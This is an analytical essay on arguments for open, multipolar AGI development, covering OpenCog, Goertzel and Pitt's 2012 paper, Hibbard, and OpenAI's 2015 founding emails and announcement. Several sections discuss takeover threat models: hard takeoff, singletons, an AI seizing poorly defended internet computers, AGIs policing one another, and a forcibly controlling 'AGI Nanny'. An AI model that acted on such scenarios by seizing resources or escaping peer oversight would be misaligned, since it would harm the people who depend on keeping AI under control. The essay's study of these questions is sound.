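# Open and Multipolar AGI as a Safety Strategy: From OpenCog to OpenAI and SingularityNET

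## What "open" and "many" mean in the debate about safe AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with intellectual abilities as broad as a human's or broader. Some people trying to build it have argued that it would be safer to develop it in public, and to have many such systems controlled by many people instead of a single one. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who led the open-source AGI project OpenCog, was defending open development by 2010. OpenAI's founders made a similar case in 2015, and Goertzel's later venture SingularityNET, a marketplace for AI services that runs on a blockchain, tried to build the idea into software. Critics have replied that openness could give dangerous tools to people who would misuse them and leave careful developers no time for precautions.

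### The basic terms

Unlike narrow AI, such as a program that plays chess very well and does nothing else, an AGI could learn chess, then contract law, then a trade that didn't exist when it was built. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) makes this distinction for simplicity and adds that the real boundary may be less clear.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the nonprofit Singularity Institute, introduced the term "Friendly AI", which Goertzel and Pitt (2012) trace to 2001 in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*. It means advanced AI that reliably acts for human benefit, and also the programme of designing such an AI before anyone builds AGI. A Friendly AI told to end a famine would grow and ship food, not kill people so that fewer need to eat.

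In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2016) divides the trouble that advanced AI could cause into two problems. The control problem is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. If a hospital tells its AI to shorten the waiting list and the AI deletes names from it, the designers have failed to solve this problem. The political problem is how to ensure that those whom AI empowers use it for the common good. This problem can remain even when the control problem is solved, for example if a general's AGI carries out his plan for a coup as he intended.

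A hard takeoff is a jump from modest to vastly superhuman AI that happens too fast for others to respond. For example, a system might do a junior programmer's work in March and outthink every laboratory and government on Earth by April. Authors differ on how fast a hard takeoff must be. LessWrong's *ai takeoff* entry gives minutes, days or months. Sotala and Yampolskiy allow a few years, because even that might be too little time for society to react. In a soft takeoff, AI still becomes vastly superhuman, but slowly enough for people to keep correcting it.

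The usual reason for expecting a jump is that an AI could work on its own design. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, compares this to interest on a bond. An investor who spends the interest gains a fixed amount each year, so the gains after time t are y = m·t, where m is the rate. An investor who reinvests it gains in proportion to the current holding, dy/dt = m·y, so the holding grows exponentially, as e^(m·t). An AI that rewrites its own thinking procedures likewise uses its gains to make further gains. Yudkowsky expected this process either to die out or to accelerate sharply, since steady progress would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. A commenter on the post objected that m can take any value, so the equation doesn't distinguish fast growth from slow. That seems right about the equation, but Yudkowsky's case also relied on sudden windfalls, such as an AI taking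 over all the poorly defended computers on the internet, and he declined to put numbers on the speed.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. An elected world parliament that no army could defy would be a singleton, and so would a dictator with the same power. The opposite is a multipolar outcome, in which many advanced AIs or AI owners have comparable power and none can dominate. An example is a world where a dozen states and companies each have an AGI and cannot disarm one another.

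Critics of openness fear race dynamics and proliferation. A race dynamic is competition that pushes developers to give up safety for speed, as when a firm skips six months of tests because its rival is five months behind. Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to more actors, including careless or malicious ones. Publishing the recipe for a deadly virus would be an example.

### Four things that "open" can mean

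From here on, "open development" means promptly publishing science and code so that anyone can use and build on them. This is also Bostrom's default sense, though he separates it from openness about data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. For example, a developer can announce what its system can do without showing how it does it.

Openness may instead mean releasing weights. A modern AI model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, the weights, which are set by training and account for most of the cost. Someone with only the program must pay for the training again, while someone who also has the weights and the hardware can run the model at once and modify it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Releasing the weights alone does not disclose the training data or the method, so a company can do it and still keep much of its science to itself. Bostrom's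 2016 list has no separate entry for weights, though much of the later argument has been about them.

The laboratory may also let anyone take part in development, as the Linux project does. That goes well beyond publication, since a company can post finished code every month and accept no changes from outsiders. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had tried it with Vis5D, a three-dimensional visualization program that he made open source in 1989. *Open Source AI* (Hibbard, 2008) reports that none of his fears came true and that the generosity of users kept surprising him. He calls this evidence anecdotal, and it concerns how well strangers cooperate on a harmless program that nobody had much reason to misuse.

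The remaining sense is sharing the benefits. This is separate from publishing code, since a laboratory could keep its code secret and still pay its profits out to the public, or publish everything while the gains went to whoever owned the most computers. Sharing the benefits matters for safety as well as fairness because, as Bostrom points out, developers who expect a full share even if they lose the race have less reason to hurry.

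### Three claims that people run together

Advocates of open AGI often combine three claims: that open development is safer, that many AIs are safer than one, and that widely shared control is fairer. Any of them could be true while the others are false.

Suppose one group publishes an open-source AGI and everybody copies it. Thousands of engineers read and repair the code, so openness makes the AGI safer than anything the group could have built alone. But every copy has the same design, so any flaw the engineers missed is in all of them. If that flaw turns one AGI against its owner, the others offer no protection, so having many AGIs has added nothing to safety.

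Suppose that ten governments each build an AGI in secret. The ten systems are similarly powerful but have unrelated designs, and no outsider has checked any of them. If one goes wrong, the other nine might still contain it, which is the benefit people hope for from a multipolar world. That benefit would require neither openness nor shared control, because the systems are secret and the countries' citizens have no say in what they do.

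Fair control can also exist without the other two. An elected world government might build a single AGI in secret for fear of theft, run it, and spend the proceeds on everyone. The AGI would be a closed singleton, but control over it would be shared as widely as elections allow. Someone who fears rule by a small group can therefore consistently favour a singleton.

Separating these claims matters because evidence for one may not support the others. When a volunteer finds a dangerous bug in public code, that supports open development, but it has no bearing on whether ten AGIs would keep one another in check or on who should own them.

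### The dispute around 2010

Around 2010, two camps that knew each other well disagreed about whether a design for Friendliness had to come before AGI. The Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought it did and sought such a design. Over the following years it came to prefer closed development. Goertzel and some other builders thought that Friendliness could not be guaranteed, and sought to make AGI safe by developing it openly and step by step, with experiments on early systems.

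Goertzel gave the institute's position a name, the "Scary Idea", in a blog post of October 2010 that the IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, carried. Roughly, the idea is that anyone who succeeds in building advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. He could find no clear argument for it in print, so he assembled one himself:

- A mind drawn at random from all possible minds would very rarely be friendly to humans.
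- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon drift into having no respect for them.
- Hard takeoffs are fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level, and people will have little hope of stopping one.
- A hard takeoff that starts from anything less than provable Friendliness will probably lead to a machine that does not respect humans' right to exist.

He granted that the conclusion follows from the premises. He found the premise about random minds plausible, though he later added that nobody was proposing to build one. He doubted the other premises. Human values had changed a good deal over history and seemed robust to him, and he expected any system capable of a hard takeoff to be developed gradually. He argued that a proof of safety would depend on physics that scientists might revise and on a mathematical definition of "safe" that nobody had.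 He worried more about nasty people getting hold of early AGI. This worry counts against working openly, as he wanted to, and he admitted that the risk was real.

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, conceded part of this in March 2012. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), he said that people at the institute commonly held the Scary Idea, but that no one had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least not to his satisfaction. The lack of such an argument does not make the idea false. Goertzel's expectation of a gradual path was also an intuition, and he had said in 2010 that he could not estimate the odds of a hard takeoff with any confidence.

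Hibbard had already argued in 2008 that AI designs should be open because nobody can guarantee that an AI will be safe. The AI researcher Shane Legg had offered a proof that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky replied that he only wanted to prove that an AI would keep its friendly intentions. Hibbard answered that an AI has to carry out its intentions in the physical world, so the limit applies to them as well. Without a proof, he thought the next best approach was for as many intelligent people as possible to examine the design for flaws. He also argued that the makers of superhuman AI act on behalf of all humanity, whether they like it or not, and that people who act for others will serve themselves unless they are watched.

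Hibbard answered the objection that open code would also help malicious people by arguing that benign and competent developers, backed by the resources of democratic governments, would outcompete them. His answer assumes they would have enough time, and he thought they would, possibly years or even decades between human-level AI and an explosive rise in intelligence. If one system instead far surpasses the others within a week, outside readers have no chance to find the flaw in its code, and rival AIs are too weak to matter. Much of the disagreement about openness therefore depends on takeoff speed. However, Sotala and Yampolskiy report the argument that a slow takeoff could be just as bad, because among many competing AGIs, those least constrained by respect for human values might prevail.

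The institute adopted secrecy gradually. Yudkowsky (2001), answering a question on a mailing list, wrote that he had once planned to make the AI open source but had dropped the plan. He gave practical reasons and did not mention danger. Open-source projects, he wrote, do best when the thing to be built is well understood, when running code already does something impressive, and when a loosely connected team can do the work. In 2008 the institute and Goertzel's company Novamente jointly provided the seed money for OpenCog, while Goertzel held the title of Director of Research at the institute. MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) made secrecy an explicit policy, announcing that most results would stay inside the organisation unless someone deliberately decided to release them. MIRI feared that insights into making AI safe might also help others make it more powerful, and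 had noticed that its researchers thought more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private. It acknowledged that the policy would make collaboration with outsiders harder.

Documents show that these people influenced one another directly. Goertzel worked under the institute's name and co-edited the volume containing Hibbard's paper, which cites OpenCog and Yudkowsky. None of this is evidence of where OpenAI's founders got their version of the argument.

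### Blockchain, smart contracts and tokens

SingularityNET and similar ventures try to achieve open participation and shared control through software, whereas a company would ask the public to trust its promises. They rely on three technologies.

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep in matching copies, with no central bookkeeper. The computers add entries in batches, called blocks, and each block carries a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so altering an old entry visibly breaks the chain. A network without a single owner can use a blockchain to record who supplied a service and who paid for it.

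A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that the network's computers run as written once its conditions are met. It can hold a customer's payment and release it to the owner of a translation program when the translation arrives, but it cannot assess the translation's quality unless a person or another program judges it.

A token is a tradable unit recorded on a blockchain. Ventures use tokens for payment, for voting on how to run the network, or for both. Where each token carries one vote, whoever buys the most tokens has the most say, so a few people can control a network that runs on thousands of computers in many countries.

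## OpenCog and the 2012 case for building AGI in the open

Goertzel and his colleagues launched OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI, in 2008. The software came out of Goertzel's company Novamente, but the design was older. In *What Would It Take to Move Rapidly Toward Beneficial Human-Level AGI?*, Goertzel (2010) wrote that he had been refining the design since about 1996, and that a 45-person team at an earlier company, Webmind, had built prototypes from 1998 to 2001.

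*The Open Cognition Project*, the front page of OpenCog's wiki in early 2009, gave the project's long-term goal as speeding up the development of beneficial AGI, which included developing safety tools and protocols. Researchers would plug their own programs into a shared framework, and all the programs would use one store of knowledge, the AtomSpace. It holds concepts and the links between them, with numerical weights attached. If a language program stored the fact that a cup was on the table, a reasoning program could use that fact to plan how to fetch the cup.

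Goertzel wanted to build an "AGI toddler" first, a robot or virtual character that could respond sensibly to a request to build something surprising out of blocks. His team would then teach it and study it before going further. He estimated in 2010 that about 40% of the design existed as code. He warned that 40% of a brain doesn't give you 40% of its abilities, and that Novamente's commercial projects had largely determined which parts his team wrote. To go at full speed he wanted 33 people for five years, at a cost of about $25 million in the United States. He expected to have money for a handful. (A later rewrite, OpenCog Hyperon, became part of SingularityNET's work.)

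The Singularity Institute sponsored OpenCog alongside Novamente. From January 2008, it paid for a full-time systems engineer, Gustavo Gama, and a part-time AI developer, Joel Pitt, who later wrote the 2012 paper with Goertzel. Google paid eleven students to work on OpenCog that summer. Goertzel did not make all his work open source. UMBC ebiquity's *Ben Goertzel*, a biography from about 2008, credits him with both OpenCog and the proprietary Novamente Cognition Engine.

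The institute's support faded after Michael Vassar took over its leadership from Tyler Emerson. According to Goertzel, the institute decided that OpenCog was outside its focus. He says he had directed no other research there, so he gave up the title of Director of Research but stayed on as an adviser. Two years later, Goertzel and Pitt wrote that the institute had recently come to prefer closed approaches. Neither account gives OpenCog's openness as the reason the institute withdrew its support.

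### Why Goertzel kept building

When Goertzel blogged about OpenCog in autumn 2010, some commenters told him they hoped it would fail so that it wouldn't kill everybody. One compared building AGI without being certain of its safety to committing the Holocaust. Goertzel replied with *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), the post that named the "Scary Idea".

He doubted the idea's premises and also objected to the remedy, which was to stop building until someone had a provably safe design. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that he thought might lead to provable safety, but it needed far too much computing power to be practical. He suspected that any AGI running on realistic hardware would be somewhat unpredictable. He also thought that people understand their own values mostly through habit, empathy and experience, so an AGI would learn them best by dealing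 with people, a kind of learning that offers no guarantees.

He also saw drawbacks to waiting. People were dying of diseases that AGI might cure, other dangerous technologies were advancing, and the rest of the world would not stop just because he did.

He proposed building early systems such as artificial toddlers and household robots, studying their ethics as well as their thinking, and developing a theory from the results. Humanity would then decide together whether to go on to superhuman AI, pause, or do something else.

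This plan is only safe if the early systems can't undergo a hard takeoff while people are still studying them. Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was very unlikely before some system had obviously shown the intelligence of a very clever human, which would give everyone a warning. If he was wrong, the experiment could itself cause the catastrophe. Neither he nor his critics had evidence to settle the matter. He also didn't explain how humanity would make its joint decision.

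Goertzel wrote surprisingly little about openness in the post. He recommended proceeding "carefully and openly", but didn't explain how he would then keep early AGI away from the nasty people he worried about. He and Pitt took up that problem in 2012.

### The argument for openness

Goertzel and Pitt think nobody can guarantee a Friendly AGI, so they look for ways to improve the odds. They make nine proposals: equip AGI to acquire several kinds of ethical knowledge, teach it ethics in stages, give it stable, hierarchical goals, keep its early self-improvement slow and involve people in it, connect it closely to the internet and its users, help people with opposing views reach consensus, create a mutually supportive community of AGIs, advance the software and the ethical theory together, and build advanced AGI sooner. Before presenting these proposals, they briefly discuss whether open or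 closed development is safer. They call their preference for openness intuitive, say they won't argue for it rigorously, and accept that there are arguments on the other side.

The argument begins with distrust of self-appointed elites who claim to know what is best for everyone, even if they are "genuine saints". A small group could mean well and still be wrong about what billions of other people want.

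They trust collective intelligence more. An open project can draw on what they call the Global Brain, the people, computers and stored information linked through the internet. They cite Linus's law, the programmers' maxim that if enough people look at the code, every bug will be easy for someone to find. Outside theorists can also find flaws in the design. This scrutiny matters because a team can have a sound theory of safety and still write a program that doesn't follow it.

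This seems right for ordinary bugs, but less clearly so for an AGI's values. Everyone agrees that a crash is a fault, but Goertzel and Pitt acknowledge that nobody has specified precisely what Friendliness means. Two competent readers could study the same goal system and disagree about whether it had a fault, though openness would at least let them debate it. The law also depends on many people examining the code, and OpenCog's community was small. About 30 people came to its developers' meeting in October 2008.

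The paper next argues that secrecy doesn't reliably keep AGI away from bad people. Someone may subvert the leaders of a secret project, an outside power may seize it by force, or a member may defect for money or power or after a quarrel. These risks are plausible, but they show only that a closed project might lose its secrets, whereas an open one makes its code available to everyone from the start. A better reason to prefer openness, which the paper doesn't spell out, is that few people could match a thief who stole a secret AGI, whereas defenders would also have the code if it were public.

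Goertzel and Pitt admit that terrorists or other malevolent groups could fork an open AGI project, copying the code and developing their own version, and make something terribly destructive. But they observe that although there are many terrorist groups and knowledge of many very dangerous technologies is already public, these groups make little use of it, apparently because their members can seldom turn published science into working technology. They add that nobody can estimate how strong this protection is or how far it would apply to AGI.

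This protection comes from the hard work terrorists must still do to turn textbook knowledge into a working device. An open-source AGI would come with much of that work already done, and a capable one might help them with the rest. So the observation supports publishing theory more than it supports publishing a finished system.

### A community of AGIs

None of this shows that many AGIs are safer than one. For that, Goertzel and Pitt turned to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. In *Creating a Cooperative Future*, a February 2009 talk to the Bay Area Artificial Intelligence Group, Omohundro (2009) argued that conflict between intelligent machines would drain both sides' resources. Each would make its own structure so complex that the other wasted resources trying to sense and predict it. Posing a hard problem takes less computation than solving one (assuming that P does not equal NP, an unproved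 conjecture), so a weaker machine might hold out against a stronger one. Both would then have a reason to make peace. However, a much stronger machine might not need to understand a weaker one to destroy it, and Omohundro's slides leave open whether the side with more matter and energy simply wins.

He assumed that some machines would not be designed to cooperate, and he expected peace to require enforcement. In the society he described, machines monitor one another, groups of them enforce the rules, and machines that fail to punish offenders are punished too. The rules limit how powerful any individual can become and prevent some kinds of collusion. He modeled this on how the immune system protects the body from cancer and how the police protect society from criminals.

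In Goertzel and Pitt's simpler version, if one member of a society of AGIs with roughly similar ethics goes wrong, the others can correct it. Suppose that a hundred AGIs each run a city's hospitals, and one starts turning away expensive patients. The other ninety-nine can notice the change only if the AGIs can inspect one another's minds, will object only if they share an ethical outlook, and can stop it only if they have comparable power.

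Inspection was a problem even in theory. It would be easiest in a system like Cyc, a long-running project that stored knowledge as explicit logical statements in a standard vocabulary, so that one copy could readily follow another's reasoning. But most AGI researchers doubted that such a system could become an AGI on feasible hardware. OpenCog mixed explicit logic with patterns that are harder to read. Its designers had planned a way to translate between minds, called Psynese, but had not built it by 2012.

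The conditions also conflict to some extent. The easiest way to get AGIs that share ethics and understand one another is to give them the same design, but then they will also have the same flaws. If all hundred hospital AGIs gradually come to undervalue patients who are expensive to treat, none of them will notice the error.

Goertzel and Pitt compare such a community with BitTorrent, a file-sharing network whose programs limit users who download without uploading, and with Bitcoin, which handles payments without a central bank. Both networks work well as long as most participants behave as the designers intended. They argue that in a very large network, any one person is exceedingly unlikely to control enough computers to change that.

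The Bitcoin comparison is useful for thinking about control, but less so for ethics. A Bitcoin computer can check a digital signature by calculation, but an AGI has no similar way to calculate whether its neighbour has become callous. The comparison also holds only if no participant can acquire most of the network's computing power, which people fear a runaway AGI would do.

They concede that a society of AGIs gives no protection if one member undergoes a hard takeoff while its ethics change, since the rest would still disapprove but be too weak to act. This is the most serious weakness in their case. They suggest that the outlier might have trouble taking over the resources of a largely uniform community before the others responded, but that helps only if the others have time to respond.

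"Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness" proposes slowing takeoff by giving AGIs a strong built-in motive to consult people and other AGIs whenever they modify themselves. Openness makes this motive harder to sustain, because anyone with the code could remove it. A developer in a hurry would have a reason to do so, since consultation takes time.

The person who posted Goertzel and Pitt's paper to LessWrong for discussion thought its approach would fail in a hard takeoff or a serious "hardware overhang", where far more computing power is available than the first AGI needs. The poster thought it might work if a hard takeoff were possible but didn't come immediately after the first AGI systems. Drawing on Bitcoin, another reader proposed keeping an AGI's goals in a similar ledger, where members would spend earned reputation to change them. The proposal resembles later attempts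 to govern AI through tokens, but the thread contains no evidence that anyone involved in those attempts had read it.

### AGI sooner, and the AGI Nanny

Goertzel and Pitt worry about the safety of AGI, and this is partly why they want it developed sooner. They reason that hardware and programming tools keep improving, so the same ideas would take longer to develop in 2012 than in 2022. Doing the work while it is slow would give researchers time to develop ethical theory alongside it. If they wait, somebody who cares little about ethics may later rush ahead by brute force.

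They also thought governments were unlikely to ban AGI. Before a dramatic breakthrough, no regulator could separate AGI research from useful narrow AI, and a workshop of a dozen experts had failed to agree on a definitive test. After a breakthrough, some countries would continue the research for the advantage it gave them, and a secret AGI project is harder to detect than a nuclear test. A failed ban might leave AGI development to the countries least concerned with safety.

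If AGI is coming anyway, an early start gives researchers something to study while it is still weak, but it doesn't stop hardware from improving. Brute-force developers in 2022 could still use ideas published in 2012, and run them on much faster machines. The early start therefore has to help safety research more than it helps those developers, and Goertzel and Pitt estimate neither effect. One LessWrong reader called the recommendation a little shaky and correctly noted that it suited Goertzel's own interests. That is a reason to examine the argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

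They also consider an "AGI Nanny" as a way to keep AGI from advancing faster than ethics. It would have at least human intelligence, great power to watch and police the world, and no desire to redesign or copy itself. It would forcibly prevent anyone from creating highly advanced AGI too early, and give up control once people understood the technology well enough.

This proposal is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Such a Nanny would be a singleton, and it would have to stop people from using open AGI code in the way that open code allows. Someone would also have to choose its goals and decide what counts as understanding AGI well enough. A small group making those choices would be the kind of elite that Goertzel and Pitt distrust. Just before introducing the Nanny, they write that an all-powerful world government could control the pace of development but that history shows the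 downsides of such arrangements, an objection that also applies to the Nanny.

They don't recommend building a Nanny, though. They ask how it could come to power ethically and what would happen if it behaved unpredictably, before setting the idea aside. In Goertzel's 2010 post, a Nanny is one of the things humanity might choose collectively after studying early AGIs. That would answer the worry about elites if there were a way to make such a choice, but the 2012 paper gives reason to doubt it, describing international agreement as slow and difficult even on obvious threats like nuclear weapons. The paper also imagines one team building a Nanny while another hurries towards self-improving AGI, each with its own fork of the same code, and in that case openness would have helped both teams.

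### Hibbard's version

Hibbard had published his own case for open-source AI in 2008, with more emphasis on politics. He feared that AI might let a small group take dictatorial control over everyone else, and he wanted the law to recognise AI designers' duty to the rest of humanity. He also thought openness would reassure people that they, and experts they trusted, had a part in the decisions.

Unlike Goertzel and Pitt, he answers the comparison with nuclear weapons in his paper. He wrote that secrecy has arguably worked for nuclear and biological weapons because they are good only for killing. The elites who control them have reasons not to use them, since doing so would destroy productive capacity and the elites' own legitimacy. An elite that used AI selfishly would gain power without losing productive capacity, and it could use the AI to stop anyone else from building one. This is a good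 reason to fear secret AI in the hands of a few, but a weaker reason to publish, because AI can also help someone kill, and the weapons comparison still holds for that use.

People disagree about whether a proof of Friendliness is possible, but Hibbard valued openness even if someone found one. Mathematical proofs often contain mistakes that other mathematicians find after publication, and outsiders would need to see the code to check that it met the proof's conditions.

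He disagreed with Goertzel and Pitt about governments. His case relied on democratic governments, and he thought voice interfaces and household robots would give the public time to prepare. He found the Singularity Institute's position puzzling because it wanted strict constraints on AI while its long-time leader expressed contempt for politics. He was in effect asking who would enforce the constraints if governments didn't.

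Hibbard had his own reasons for his position, including his experience with Vis5D, but he also had some connection to OpenCog. His paper is listed directly after the one introducing OpenCog among the workshop papers for AGI-08, the first conference on AGI. Goertzel and Pitt's reference list includes Hibbard's 2002 book but not the 2008 paper, so it doesn't show that they took their argument from him. Hibbard returned to the subject in 2016 to answer critics.

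Goertzel later linked to Hibbard's paper, his own paper with Pitt, OpenCog and OpenAI on a single web page about open AI. He noted there that OpenAI was starting with open-source development but had made no long-term commitment to it. The page shows that he saw OpenAI as a related project, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's founders had read him or Hibbard.

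## OpenAI's founding argument in 2015: many AIs, available to everyone

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, in an email that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. Google owned DeepMind, a London laboratory that was trying to build AGI. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would belong to the world through a non-profit but pay its researchers as a start-up would.

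That project became OpenAI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects its early emails, which Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's blog posts made public. In June Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. The new laboratory would try to build general AI before anyone else and use it to give individuals more power, which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it wasn't obvious what that meant, Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz would decide. They would keep discussing which work to open-source and which not to. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

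In the emails, the fear of Google came first, and the idea of distributing AI widely came a month later, with publication still undecided. If the plan worked, the founders would for a while hold the same power they didn't want Google to have, and everyone else would have to trust them to give it away.

Altman planned some internal checks. In an October email described in Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, Altman proposed a Safety Board, starting with himself and Musk, that would hold a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. On 20 November he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that could compromise humanity's safety.

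Musk wavered on the legal form. He replied that day that an ordinary corporation with a parallel non-profit would probably be better, a remark OpenAI later published in its dispute with him. In another email that month, he proposed an independent charity to distribute strong AI widely. He wanted to call it Freemind because its intelligence would be freely available to all, the opposite of what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach".

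### The announcement

OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) noted that the date coincided with the Neural Information Processing Systems meeting, the biggest technical conference on AI. Greg Brockman, former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, and Ilya Sutskever, a deep-learning researcher from Google, wrote the announcement with their team. They described OpenAI as a non-profit research company that would try to benefit humanity as a whole and had no need to make money. They argued that nobody could predict when human-level AI would come within reach, but that the world would then need a leading laboratory willing to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest.

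The text that Conn (2015) reproduced that day in *OpenAI Announced* states that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The word "safely" makes distribution conditional. It seems to have been a late addition, since the drafts that Musk and Altman exchanged three days earlier proposed spreading the technology "as broadly as possible", without that condition.

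The word no longer appears in the announcement on OpenAI's site (OpenAI, 2015), which now reads "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". It may have been removed by 17 December 2015, when the Slate Star Codex essay *Should AI Be Open?* quoted the sentence without it, though the essayist could have shortened the quotation. No document shows who made the change or why.

OpenAI's promises about publication were weaker than its name suggests. It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, so a researcher could hold back a result without breaking any promise. It would also share its patents, "if any", with the world. OpenAI promised to collaborate freely with other institutions, but it didn't invite the public to help build its systems, the way the Linux project does, and it said nothing about releasing model weights.

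OpenAI announced that its funders had committed $1 billion and that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years. The funders included Musk, Altman, Brockman, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services and the Indian technology company Infosys. Musk had proposed the $1 billion figure in November. He told Brockman that they needed a much bigger number than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook, and that he would cover whatever the others didn't provide.

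Much less money actually arrived. According to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), OpenAI says it raised under $45 million from Musk and over $90 million from other donors as a non-profit. techyes' *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial* (2026) describes an email in which Musk's money manager put Musk's gifts at $15.4 million for 2016 and $16 million for 2017.

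### Why many AIs would be safe

The announcement didn't explain why spreading AI widely would be safer than keeping it in a few hands. Musk and Altman did so in an interview with the technology journalist Steven Levy, which Slate Star Codex quotes. Put in order, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI should be an extension of individual human wills.
2. Many AIs are better than a few, because if one AI were vastly more powerful than everything else, nothing could counteract it when it went wrong or fell into bad hands.
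3. Most people are good, and together they can contain the few who are not.
4. So if everyone has AI, the many AIs will contain the occasional bad actor.

Levy asked whether OpenAI would be empowering Dr. Evil, the film villain, if he used its work. Musk said they had debated this quite a bit. Altman replied that humans already protect themselves against Dr. Evil because most people are good and their collective force contains the rest. He thought "many, many AIs" were far more likely to stop a bad actor than a single supreme AI was. He thought it would be really bad if Dr. Evil got hold of that single AI. He was considering potentially dangerous software too, since he expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence one day.

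The comparison with human society leaves out that good people also rely on police and courts to contain criminals, and that one criminal can usually do only limited damage. If a million people have equally capable AIs and one of them uses his to write fraudulent emails, the other AIs can filter the emails, and Altman's answer works. But if he has his AI design a contagious virus, the defenders' AIs may design a vaccine just as quickly, and people will still have to manufacture and inject it while the virus spreads. Whether the good majority wins depends on how hard the particular attack is to defend against, and neither Musk nor Altman discussed this with Levy.

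The argument also works only if the AIs are about equally powerful, and people with the same published code can have very different amounts of computing power. Altman told Levy that people who repurposed OpenAI's work would not have to share the result. Google could therefore use everything OpenAI published, add its own secret improvements, and run the result on far more machines. Everyone would have better AI, but Google could still be as far ahead as before, which is a serious gap in the argument because the project began from fear of Google.

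The argument also assumes that AIs do what their users want, which means that someone has solved the control problem. Altman mentioned that a single dominant AI might go "off the rails", but he offered many AIs as the remedy without asking what would happen if they all had the same fault. Within a week, critics attacked this assumption and the founders' neglect of a hard takeoff.

Altman also promised Levy more than he had planned in private. He told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone, but about three weeks earlier he had told Musk that dangerous technology would need the board's consent. Mentioning the board would have given him a better answer about Dr. Evil, though it would have made the project sound less open.

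Brockman was more careful in March 2016, when a fact-checker from *Wired* asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. In a draft answer that Musk approved, he wrote that doing so was best in the short term but might not be later, for example if a technology was potentially dangerous. He added that OpenAI would always give away the benefits of its research, a promise it could keep without publishing anything.

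### The 2012 case and the 2015 case

OpenAI's argument resembles the one that Goertzel and Pitt had published three years earlier. The table sets the two side by side.

| Claim | The 2012 case | OpenAI's founders |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone stop AGI? | Bans would probably fail, so careful people should start early | Almost certainly not, so someone other than Google should get there first |
| Who must not control it? | Any self-appointed elite, even a saintly one | A single company or person, above all Google |
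| Why are many AIs safer? | AGIs with similar ethics correct one that goes wrong | Good people's AIs contain a bad person's |
| What does openness add? | Outsiders find flaws, and many minds contribute | Everyone gets to use the technology |
| What about malicious users? | They seldom manage to turn published science into weapons | Good users will outnumber and contain them |
| What if takeoff is hard? | The other AGIs may be too weak to respond | Musk and Altman gave Levy no answer |

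Both cases rest on distrust of concentrated control and the idea that many actors are safer than a few, and both treat openness as a means to that safety. But the distrust goes deeper in the 2012 paper, where Goertzel and Pitt objected to any small group that claims to know what is best for everyone. Altman's June plan gave the final decision on hard cases to five people he had picked, and Musk agreed without objection. The founders evidently minded Google's control more than control by a few. In 2017 they split over which of them would have control.

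The two arguments also picture the AIs differently. OpenAI's founders mostly spoke of AIs as tools that people use, whereas the 2012 paper described AGIs as agents that police one another. If a landlord asked his AGI to frighten elderly tenants out of their flats, the kind described in 2012 would have its own ethics and might refuse, and if it didn't, other AGIs might step in. An AI that is only a tool would do what he asked, so the tenants would need other people, with AIs of their own, to defend them. If an AI instead started harming tenants against its owner's wishes, the goodness of most people would be little protection, because no person would have chosen the harm. The 2012 paper at least proposed a way to handle this, although it required AGIs that could read one another's minds.

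The contrast isn't absolute. Altman spoke of AIs that would "work to stop" bad actors, and Brockman told *Wired* that "many agents with about the same capabilities" could keep any one bad actor in check. By "agents" he may have meant AIs, or people equipped with them. He added that he wouldn't claim to have all the answers. But neither he nor Altman mentioned AGIs inspecting one another or sharing an ethical outlook, the conditions on which the 2012 proposal depends.

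The difference over openness had larger consequences. Goertzel and Pitt, like Hibbard, wanted outsiders to check the code for flaws. Neither the announcement nor the founders' answers to Levy used this argument. The founders wanted people to have AI, and people can use an AI without seeing its code. If OpenAI had kept its code secret and let everyone use its systems cheaply, most of Altman's argument to Levy would still have held, but outsiders could not have checked the code, which was one of Goertzel and Pitt's main reasons for openness.

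### Did the founders take the argument from Goertzel?

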